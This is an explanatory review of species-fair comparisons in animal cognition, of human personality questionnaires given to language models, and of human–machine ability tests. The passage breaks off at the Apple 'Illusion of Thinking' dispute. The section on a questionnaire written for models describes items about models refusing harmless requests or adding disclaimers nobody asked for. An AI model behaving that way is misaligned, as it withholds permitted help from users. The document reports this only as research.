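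Bitterman used this approach to study reversal learning, in which an animal first gets food for choosing A over B, then for choosing B over A, and so on. Rats make fewer errors with each reversal. The fish in his early experiments did not improve, but later experiments, some from his own laboratory, showed that goldfish can improve under other training conditions. A difference between species that persists across several variations in training may therefore still disappear under another.

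A species difference can also remain when both species can handle the task. *Patterned-String Tasks* compares two kinds of parrot, galahs and cockatiels. Most birds of both species pulled up food on a hanging string without training, although galahs use their feet when they eat and cockatiels do not. The galahs held the string with their feet, while the cockatiels drew it up through the beak or stepped on the loop. The galahs did better on the tasks that required working out where the strings led, and a lack of pulling skill does not convincingly explain the difference.

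Systematic variation is laborious. Four suspected barriers with five levels each give 625 combinations, and testing each barrier separately may miss two that matter only together. It also can't rule out a barrier that nobody has thought of. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the British psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed decades of experiments and argued that none had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two groups of non-human vertebrates. Whenever one species did worse than another, a difference in perception, movement or motivation could be responsible. He therefore proposed assuming that there are no differences in intelligence between these groups until someone proves otherwise. Schubiger and colleagues still mention this null hypothesis as one possible reading of the mixed evidence on general ability in primates.

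Critics objected that Macphail's hypothesis is untestable. If a goldfish fails a task, a defender can point to a barrier, and if it still fails after the researcher removes that barrier, the defender can suggest another, and so on indefinitely. Macphail had a fair point about the burden of proof, since a failure is weak evidence of inability when a barrier may have caused it. But the lack of a proven difference between goldfish and pigeons is also weak evidence that they are equally intelligent, so his argument supports suspending judgment better than it supports equality.

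A researcher can avoid endless excuses by requiring evidence for a barrier that is independent of the failure it is meant to explain. The shape of a gibbon's hand meets this standard because anyone can examine it without testing the gibbon. The success of gibbons with repositioned strings and the early trials of de Waal's chimpanzees also meet it. The low motivation of the Swedish gibbons doesn't, since its main sign was that they stopped trying a task they could not do. Suddendorf and Collier-Baker looked for independent evidence that their gibbons were uninterested in marks and found that they were interested.

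The same standard applies to researchers who claim that a species lacks an ability. They need evidence that the animals could see the stimuli and work the apparatus, and that they wanted the reward. Researchers can often get this evidence by testing the animals on an easier task with the same apparatus and reward. It doesn't rule out every barrier, but anyone who suspects another can say what it is and how to look for it.

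### Children and apes on the same battery

The largest comparison of this kind, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes, and the social ones concerned learning from others, communicating and understanding what others see or intend. It tested whether humans are more intelligent in general or have special skills for learning from other people. Greater general intelligence should give the children an advantage in both kinds of task.

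The averages favoured the second idea. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for each domain and for some of the tasks.

| Domain or task | Trials | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Keeping track of food when its location changes | 9 | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 6 | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to get food | 1 | 23 | 74 | 38 |
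| All social tasks | | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 3 | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a person's cue to find hidden food | 9 | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to get hidden food | 4 | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Following a person's gaze | 9 | 45 | 22 | 17 |

The equal scores in the physical domain depend on which tasks are in it. Children did better at using noise to find food, while chimpanzees did better at using a stick and tracking food that had been moved. The stick task was a single trial, but it counted for a quarter of the causality scale and therefore a twelfth of the domain. Without that task, the children's physical average would be about 73 percent and the chimpanzees' about 67 percent.

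The social result also depends on a few trials. The domain score is the average of three scales, and one of these consists only of the three trials on copying a solution. That scale accounts for about two thirds of the 38-point gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, children average about 68 percent and chimpanzees 48, which leaves a gap of about 20 points, compared with none in the other domain.

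Guessing makes the two domains harder to compare because lucky successes are possible on 90 percent of the physical tasks but only 33 percent of the social ones. Suppose an animal that doesn't know the answer has a 50 percent chance of guessing it. An animal that knows the answer 80 percent of the time will then score 90, and one that knows it 40 percent of the time will score 70, so a 40-point difference in knowledge becomes a 20-point difference in scores. This makes physical differences look smaller than social ones, although it could not turn a real advantage into an exact tie.

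### Five objections to comparing apes with children

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined this study and eight others that reported an advantage for children. They modelled their critique on Gould's attack on the US Army tests, and argued that the studies confounded species with other differences:

- Testing environment: the apes were in cages and the children were not.
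- Preparation: the children had grown up with people who pointed at things and handed them over, while most of the apes had not.
- Sampling: the researchers took whatever apes a zoo or sanctuary had, but recruited children mainly through advertisements.
- Procedure: the two groups did not get the same test.
- Age: only one of the nine studies had any overlap in age between children and apes.

In a study by Povinelli and Eddy, apes had to point through a hole at one of two people. The researchers could not teach the children to do this, so they let them place a hand on a handprint instead. Another study admitted only infants who already pointed, but did not apply this condition to the apes. In a 1997 study by Tomasello and colleagues, children were better than apes at finding objects from a pointing gesture. However, only two of the eight apes had grown up in a human cultural environment,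 and Leavens found that these two did about as well as the children. Two animals are a very small sample, but they are enough to show that an ape can succeed.

Upbringing appears to matter for gibbons as well. *Captive gibbons (Hylobatidae) use different referential cues in an object-choice task* concludes that gibbons can use human signals to find food, and that growing up among people can have a decisive effect on their behaviour. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three bonobos with long experience of people. The bonobos pointed to a hidden treat more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. Such results show what some apes can do, but can't show how common these abilities are in their species.

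The clearest evidence that procedure matters concerns distance. Van der Goot and colleagues put toys out of reach of one-year-old children and food out of reach of apes. About half of the children pointed from where they were, but none of the 10 apes gestured until they had gone as close to the food as possible. The researchers concluded that only humans assume enough common ground with a partner to communicate from a distance. But the toys were less than 2 metres from the children, while the food was 6 metres from the apes.

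Leavens and colleagues then showed food to 166 chimpanzees at about the distance used with the children. Roughly half communicated from a distance and half moved closer first, a split statistically indistinguishable from the children's. If each of the 10 apes in the first study had had a 50 percent chance of signalling from a distance, the probability that none would do so would have been about one in a thousand, so chance is unlikely to explain the first result.

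This refutes the claim that apes don't communicate from a distance. It is weaker evidence that distance alone caused the original difference, because the second study was observational and differed from the first in many other ways. Testing the same apes and children at both 2 and 6 metres would directly apply Bitterman's method. Equal proportions also don't show that children and chimpanzees understand their partner in the same way.

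Researchers can also interpret the same behaviour differently depending on the species. Povinelli and colleagues argued in 1999 that an animal with a sophisticated understanding of attention would ignore the exact direction of a person's eyes in one condition of their test. Three-year-old children ignored it and chimpanzees did not, so the researchers concluded that chimpanzees understood attention less well. Thomas and colleagues later found that human adults behaved like the chimpanzees, which by the original argument would mean that adults understand attention less well than three-year-olds.

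### What Herrmann and colleagues can answer

The critique fits some of the nine studies better than others. Leavens and colleagues write that none of them made any apparent attempt to match the testing environments, but Herrmann and colleagues tested the children and some of the apes through the same kind of Plexiglas window, with holes for a finger. All three species did the same tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, in close contact with their caretakers. Some differences remained, such as a parent accompanying each child and some apes sitting behind a mesh panel.

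Herrmann and colleagues had also anticipated several objections in 2007. They acknowledged that humans had designed and run the tests, but reported that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it had made no significant difference whether the animals dealt with a human or a member of their own species. Lack of boldness could not explain the apes' low social scores, because in a separate test the children were shyer of new things than the apes, or less interested in them, and bolder apes did better only on the physical tasks.

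Fear of the tester or boredom should have lowered the apes' physical scores as well, yet the chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks. This is a strong argument against any barrier that affects all tasks alike, but it doesn't exclude one that affects mainly the social tasks, such as lack of practice with human gestures. The missing correlation between boldness and social scores doesn't exclude such a barrier either, because if all the chimpanzees had equally little practice, it would lower every chimpanzee's social score without producing a correlation.

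Age is a serious problem because comparing toddlers with older apes could produce part of the pattern that Herrmann and colleagues attributed to evolution. Their chimpanzees were 10 years old on average. Schubiger and colleagues review studies with the same battery in which older chimpanzees tended to do better on most physical tasks but worse at following gaze and at choosing gestures to suit the other individual's attention. Herrmann and colleagues chose young children to test them before schooling could make a difference, but this doesn't explain the age of the apes. A comparison with only the youngest chimpanzees, which were three years old, would be fairer, though there may have been too few of them.

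The design of the social tasks can matter too. Schubiger and colleagues list experiments in which apes became better at using a person's cue to find food when the containers were further apart or when the person competed with them for the food. Results from redesigned tasks have also changed the views of some researchers whom Leavens and colleagues criticise. In 1999, Call and Tomasello reported that apes failed a test of whether they understand that others can have false beliefs. In 2016, they published a study with Christopher Krupenye and others that tracked apes' eyes while the apes watched films. The apes looked in anticipation at the place where an actor wrongly believed an object was. Unlike the earlier test, this one did not require them to choose a container, which may have been the barrier.

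The evidence makes it likely that two-year-old children learn more readily from a human demonstration than sanctuary apes do. Testing Herrmann and colleagues' further claim, that humans evolved special social skills, requires comparing children with apes that had a similar upbringing. Apes raised in human homes are rare, and raising them that way is hard to justify ethically.

### Why formal tests of invariance are rare

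Before comparing averages, psychometricians would want to know whether the 16 tasks measure the same traits in children and chimpanzees. The first step is to check configural invariance, meaning that the same tasks belong together in each group. Herrmann, Hernández-Lloreda and colleagues did something close to this with 15 of the tasks in *The structure of individual differences in the cognitive abilities of children and chimpanzees* (2010). In both species, one factor covered the spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one further factor, while the children had two, one physical and one social.

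They took this as more support for the idea that humans have evolved separate social skills. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the 2007 averages. If the social tasks don't form their own factor in chimpanzees, the chimpanzees' average of 36 percent doesn't measure the same trait as the children's 74 percent. The comparison can still usefully summarize how the two groups did on these particular tasks, just as an average of five ratings can describe trust in five institutions.

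Few other data sets would allow even this check, because correlations between tasks are very imprecise in small samples. If two tasks correlate at 0.3 among 106 chimpanzees, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.46. Among 32 orangutans it runs from −0.05 to 0.59, and among eight apes, the number in Tomasello's 1997 study, it runs from −0.51 to 0.83. With eight animals, almost any two species would appear to have the same factor structure, because the sample would be too small to reveal most differences.

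Species also share few tasks, and often only a few trials of each. An analyst who wants to set aside a faulty task needs other tasks to serve as anchors, and a scale with a single task, such as Herrmann and colleagues' social learning scale, has none. When researchers adapt a task to each species, as they should, the species may have no identical items left. The analyst must then link two different tests, but no animal belongs to both species, so none can take both versions under the conditions meant for each.

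A more modest alternative is to study differences between individuals of one species, which can show whether a task measures anything stable. Schubiger and colleagues cite a study that repeated 13 tasks from the battery with some chimpanzees after two years and found that overall performance stayed much the same. But stable differences need not be differences in ability. Bold chimpanzees and orangutans did better on the physical tasks, so boldness could make scores on several tasks correlate, which a researcher might mistake for evidence of general intelligence.

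Researchers can measure such influences separately to see how much they change the results. When experimenters excluded marmosets and squirrel monkeys that needed more time because of motivational problems, the remaining animals took part more readily, but average performance on tests of memory and self-control did not change.

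## Human questionnaires given to language models

An animal that ignores the apparatus gives a researcher little to analyse, but a language model will fill in a whole personality questionnaire in seconds, whether or not its answers measure the same traits as a person's. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, so a researcher can send it a questionnaire item and record the number it returns.

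Many such studies use the Big Five, the most common way of describing human personality. Its traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and get upset).

### A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare testing language models with human questionnaires to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

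Sühr and colleagues argue that a questionnaire is designed for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, because its makers choose the items and scoring by studying that population's answers. In a language model, the items may relate to the trait differently, or the trait may not exist, just as marital satisfaction doesn't exist in someone who has never married. They accept that nobody can prove that models lack a personality, but they ask researchers to check first whether the questionnaire meets Meredith's definition of measurement invariance across people and models.

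They illustrate such a check with an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Squaring these standardised loadings shows that open-mindedness accounted for 36 percent of the variation in people's answers and 6 percent in GPT-4's. They also had to leave out 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time.

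However, a standardised loading also depends on how much the respondents differ. Suppose the item worked identically in both groups, but the trait's standard deviation across GPT-4's runs was a third of that across people. The trait would then contribute 0.36 / 9 = 0.04 to the item's variance instead of 0.36. With the residual variance still at 0.64, the loading would be √(0.04 / 0.68), or about 0.24. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might also produce weak loadings. The comparison therefore shows that the item picks up little variation in open-mindedness across repeated runs, but not that it works differently in models. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating one model as a population is disputable.

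### How one repeated answer looks like an average personality

Personality questionnaires usually include reverse-worded items. For neuroticism, an ordinary item might be "I worry about things" and a reversed one "I keep my cool". If answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the analyst subtracts each answer to a reversed item from 6, so that a higher score always means more neuroticism. A respondent who answers 4 to both items scores 4 and 2, for an average of 3, the middle of the scale.

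| Items used | Score of a respondent who always answers 4 | Score of a calm person who answers 2 to ordinary items and 4 to reversed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items only | 4 | 2 |
| Reversed items only | 2 | 2 |
| Equal numbers of both | 3 | 2 |

The calm person gets the same score from any selection of items. The other respondent seems neurotic, calm or average, depending on the selection.

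One widely used neuroticism scale has 33 ordinary and 27 reversed items. A program that printed 5 every time would score (33 × 5 + 27 × 1) / 60 = 3.2. Sühr and colleagues cite a human sample whose averages on the five traits of a similar questionnaire ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program would look like an ordinary person. They add that comparing such averages can hardly refute the idea that models have personalities, because researchers could describe an unusual score as an unusual personality.

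Acquiescence, or agreement bias, is a tendency to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10 percent for the effect in human surveys. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) measured it in models by subtracting the average score on reversed items, where an answer of 5 counts as 1, from the average score on ordinary ones. Always answering 5 therefore gives a difference of 4. The average difference among about a million people was close to zero. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 it was 1.5, far outside the usual human range. GPT-4's difference was 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people's, which is suggestive but not extraordinary.

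### Trait and bias in 56 models

The largest test of this problem is by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models 29 instruments, five for the Big Five and 24 for attitudes to risk, and compared the results with those of large human samples. They model an answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

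Here m is the middle of the scale, θ the trait and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. The response bias b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, whatever the item. A higher trait raises the answers to ordinary items and lowers those to reversed items, whereas a higher bias raises both. Respondents' average answers to the two kinds of item should therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

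The correlations for the five personality traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. Five models had given the same answer to every item, but the correlations among the remaining models were still +0.55 to +0.74.

If ρ is the correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variance that trait and bias produce together. This gives 81 to 90 percent in models and 9 to 16 percent in people. The percentages restate the correlations, so they are not separate evidence. They describe only differences between respondents. If all models were equally agreeable, bias would account for nearly all the differences between them, even if each model had only a little bias.

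The ten proprietary models, which were the most capable, were less biased than the others. Their bias was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as large for openness and extraversion. These models were available in spring 2026, and newer ones may be less biased still.

Bias also makes a questionnaire look reliable. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good or excellent. On instruments with equal numbers of reversed and non-reversed items, the correlations fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reversed items and how consistent the answers were was −0.95 in models, but only −0.41 in people.

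Bias alone would produce this pattern. On a questionnaire with ten items, five of them reversed, the 20 pairs of items worded in the same direction would correlate positively after scoring and the 25 pairs worded in opposite directions would correlate negatively, so the average correlation would be slightly below zero. The same problem affects tasks in which a model chooses between lotteries, because a preference for the letter B looks like a taste for risk if the risky lottery is always option B.

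Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so a general tendency to please does not explain the bias. Some of it may be a sensible response to the items. A model with no social life could disagree with both "I like to go to parties" and "I prefer to spend evenings at home", but the equation would count this as bias.

There is some evidence for such a reaction. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one dimension accounted for 47 percent of the variance in scores. Models at one end were more likely to endorse statements about inner experience, and models at the other end were more likely to endorse socially desirable statements. This interpretation is only partial, because six rated properties of the items, including inner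 experience and social desirability, explained just 22 percent of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension.

### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

A flawed questionnaire could still be useful if it predicted what models do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. The models then wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

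The test scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores correlated only weakly or negatively with behaviour. On sexism and racism, models with low scores tended to behave worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. The answers also depended on the order of the options. When the researchers reversed it, only 19 percent of one model's answers on the sexism test stayed the same.

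One model could not follow the instructions for the tasks, which left 16 models. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so some of the weak results are compatible with a moderate relation. Each attitude also had only one task, and the number of gender-stereotyped words in a letter is an imperfect measure of sexism. The results give no reason to trust the tests as predictors, but they don't show that the scores are unrelated to all behaviour.

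*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between questionnaire profiles and profiles based on what models are likely to write. It also reports that answers became less consistent when the items gave fewer clues to what they measured. Some of the consistency may therefore come from wording that reveals what an item measures.

### A questionnaire written for models

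Human questionnaires might fail on language models because models differ from one another in different ways than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

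The scales were very consistent, with alphas of at least 0.93, but they hardly predicted behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 answers to everyday requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human and machine ratings of the models correlated at 0.51 on average, but the questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain this low correlation, because correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible despite the noise.

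Verbosity had the highest value, 0.40, although its interval included zero and the score barely predicted how many words a model wrote. Guardedness had the lowest, −0.14, even though the human ratings were most reliable for that trait.

Checking the questionnaire only against the machine ratings could have been misleading, because scores for responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with those ratings but at 0.18 with the human ratings. This difference comes from a single test that was only just significant, so the test needs repeating.

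Questions about a specific task may predict a model's behaviour better than general personality questionnaires. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a particular task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game, and then gave them the task. Within one conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across tasks involving risk, honesty and giving in to other people's opinions, which is about as high as in people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so a model's answers tended to be more stereotyped when it reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes.

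Within one conversation, though, the model may just be staying consistent with its earlier answers, which are part of the text it continues. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relation collapsed for giving in to others but held for honesty and implicit bias. Their correlations are across different settings of the same model, whereas Jung's and Contreras's are across different models. A questionnaire could track how a model's behaviour changes with its instructions and still be useless for choosing the most honest of 25 models.

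### Models, prompts or runs

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a respondent in a study of language models, whereas in a study of human personality each respondent is a person.

| Respondents | Example | What a factor then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | The 56 models of Meyer and colleagues | How models differ from each other |
| One model with different prompts | A model told to answer as various invented characters | How its answers change with the instructions |
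| Repeated runs of one model | The 100 runs of GPT-4 | Random variation in its answers |

The result of a factor analysis depends on what counts as a respondent, because the analysis starts from the correlations between items across respondents. Suppose three models answer two items, one about adding warnings and one about writing long replies. Their averages are 2, 3 and 4 on both items, so the items correlate perfectly across models. Within the repeated runs of each model, the answers may vary at random, which would make the correlation zero. If the prompts tell one model to play cautious and reckless characters, the correlation may reflect what the model has learned about such people. An analyst would find a factor across models, none across runs, and possibly a different one across characters.

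*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), the best-known argument that personality tests can work for models, gave each model 1,250 combinations of biographical descriptions and instructions, and treated each combination as a respondent. Jung and colleagues report that the test met its standards of reliability and validity in 8 of 18 models, but note that the results may depend on the descriptions chosen. Sühr and colleagues also used invented characters in their 2023 study and did not recover the five factors found in humans. Without characters or a preset first answer, the models' answers varied too little for factor analysis. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) analysed a questionnaire on learning habits separately within each of five models, and the suggested number of factors ranged from four to seven.

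Counting runs as respondents also exaggerates the size of the sample. Contreras had 25 × 30 = 750 completed questionnaires, but a model's answers were very similar from run to run. If r is the correlation between runs of the same model, n runs of each model are worth about as much as

total number of runs / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent respondents. With r = 0.9, the 750 questionnaires are worth only about 28. Contreras therefore weighted the runs so that the sample counted as 25. This is very few for a factor analysis of 240 items. The factors appeared in both halves of the runs, but the same 25 models had supplied both halves, so this can't show whether another 25 would produce the same factors. Leaving out one developer's models at a time is a better check. Most factors survived it, but verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

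It is also unclear which models belong in the sample. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. An adapted model might count as a new respondent, a close relative of the original, or the same respondent on a different occasion. Jung and colleagues decided against factor analysis because nobody has settled which differences between models should count as individual differences.

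### Constructs defined for models

Researchers may still be able to define and measure traits for models in their own right, and Sühr and colleagues call for such tests. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) sets out what such a test requires. Lin says researchers should redefine the construct in terms of observable output and remove wording that makes sense only for humans. They should then show that scores are stable across repeated runs and rephrasings, that the items fit together as the theory predicts, and that the scores relate to other measures as expected. A test can be valid for models without supporting any comparison with people. To compare the models' average with people's, Lin also requires scalar invariance or its equivalent for rating scales.

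There is evidence that models have stable differences to measure. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how masculine a word is. They separated each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings from its reactions to particular words. These reactions accounted for 17 percent of the variance on average, and a model's reactions on one scale helped to predict its reactions on the others. This result is compatible with the study of 56 models, which Wulff also co-wrote, because models may have individual traits that human questionnaires miss. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these reactions predict any other behaviour.

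A test may also support some comparisons between models but not others. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured the cultural values of 20 models with scenarios that offer two legitimate courses of action. Changing the role, topic or language could move a model's score by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. The test can thus rank them on these scenarios, although a single score is weak evidence of how traditional a model is.

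Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the test results. This is easier to check in models than in people, because developers can retrain a model but psychologists can seldom change a person's trait. For example, developers could train a copy of a model to refuse more requests and give both versions the guardedness scale. If the copy refused twice as often but scored the same as the original, the scale would not be measuring that kind of caution.

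## Ability tests that shut out machines, or people

Ability tests have right answers, so a language model can't raise its score by agreeing with everything, as it can on a badly balanced questionnaire. But it can still fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as can a person taking a test that suits machines. Alan Turing considered both cases in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the game is too hard on the machine. Turing admitted that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Likewise, a machine might be able to think but fail the game because it thinks too differently from a person.

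Turing called this objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. On his view, passing the test is evidence that a machine thinks, but failing is not evidence that it doesn't.

The cognitive scientist Robert French took the point further in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly, and who test for flight by checking whether an object moves like a seagull on a radar screen. A helicopter would fail, though it flies. French thought an interrogator could catch any machine with questions such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, because people's answers draw on associations from a lifetime of experience. Language models learn from human text and may pick up many of these associations, so such questions are probably less effective than French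 expected. His broader point still holds, since a test of resemblance to people can miss an ability that takes another form.

### Firestone's three remedies

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) asks researchers to make "species-fair" comparisons, as psychologists try to do with infants and animals. He proposes three ways to do this and illustrates each with research on image-recognition programs.

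One approach is to give the machine human limitations. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a program classify it as a dog, although people notice nothing. But the program receives the exact numbers in the image file, while a person sees a screen through imperfect eyes, and some of the changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. The program's mistake is therefore weaker evidence than some researchers thought that machines process images in a completely different way. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that still fooled them. The altered cat also looked somewhat like a dog to people, who often called it one when they saw it only briefly.

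Researchers can also give people the machine's limitations. Image-recognition programs confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They must choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say "black and white bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the program's labels, they agreed with the program more often than they would by chance. Buckner suggests in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that such programs may correctly report what an image looks like but have no way of adding that it is really something else. Agreement above chance is a fairly weak result and doesn't show that people and programs rely on the same features.

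The last remedy is to adapt the task to each side. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Programs' accuracy seemed to decline gradually on these patches, which the researchers had chosen using people's results. When Funke and colleagues chose patches using a program's results, its accuracy dropped sharply too. This is good evidence that the pattern is not unique to people. It can't show which side recognises objects better, because each side took a different test and nothing links the scores.

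Some differences remain after such corrections. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. All nine performed at or near chance, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another. Adding human limitations could hardly help, and a restricted list of labels was not the problem, because there were only two possible answers. Firestone concludes that this difference was probably deep. The conclusion applies only to that type of network in 2020.

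### Comparing machines with an idealised person

A comparison can also be unfair because researchers define an ability by its human form, then judge machines against an exaggerated picture of how well people perform. Buckner (2021) calls this "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*

One of Buckner's examples is the complaint that machines need far more data than people. Programs often learn to label images from a collection of 14 million of them, while an infant seems to learn about a toy from a single encounter. Buckner would count that encounter as tens of thousands of examples. An infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images per second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them during sleep.

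This count is probably too generous, because successive views of one toy are very similar, and a learner gets less from them than from the same number of different photographs. Buckner is right that a fair comparison has to count experience in the same way for people and machines, but his argument does not eliminate every gap in experience between them. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could have played at most 50,000 in his life, a ratio of at least 2,000 to 1.

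### Barriers in language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, object that researchers distinguish competence from performance almost exclusively to explain away a language model's successes. They want researchers to apply the distinction to its failures too, and describe three kinds of barrier:

- Task demands: the test requires something besides the target ability.
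- Limited computation: the model has to answer before it has done enough processing.
- Interference: the model has learned a suitable method, but another process disrupts it.

An experiment by Pfau and colleagues illustrates the second kind. A model had to say whether any three numbers in a set add up to zero. It did this perfectly when it first produced a row of dots, but no better than a baseline when it had to answer at once. The dots contained no information about the problem, so they must have helped by giving the model more steps of computation. For the third kind, Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks trained on the arithmetic of remainders. These had learned a general method, but answers memorised earlier in training still interfered with it for a while.

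Two studies of grammar show how task demands can mislead. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man beside the doors is holding are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. People did better than models on the hardest sentences, but they had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. In 2023, Lampinen gave models a similar introduction by putting a few examples before the test sentences. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

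Examples may teach the grammar as well as explain the task, so Lampinen's result doesn't show what the models would have known without them. The training given to people may also do both. A researcher who wants to measure what test-takers know without practice should give none to either the people or the models.

Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". They either asked the model which sentence was better or checked which one it assigned a higher probability. The probabilities gave different and often better results. Many fluent speakers are also poor at explaining or judging grammar, which is a separate skill from following it.

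Researchers can no longer always use this remedy. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that some developers don't disclose their models' probabilities. For models that write out intermediate reasoning, the probability of an immediate answer is also a poor guide to the answer they would reach after reasoning.

People can also disagree about whether something is a barrier at all. In letter puzzles, a model sees that ABC becomes ABD and has to change MNO in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or surpassed average people on several kinds of analogy, including these. The models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, which the pair took as a sign that the models lacked general analogical ability. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting, which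 models did badly unless they could run a program. Mitchell objected that people solve the puzzles without counting. Millière and Rathkopf think people have to keep track of positions but find it easy with the alphabet in front of them.

A researcher could help settle this by separately asking the model which letter comes two places after K in the scrambled alphabet, with no analogy involved. If the model often gets this wrong, that is independent evidence of a barrier, like the shape of a gibbon's hand.

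### An unsolvable river crossing

The best-known recent dispute of this kind is over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple. It tested "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. The paper interpreted this as a fundamental limitation.

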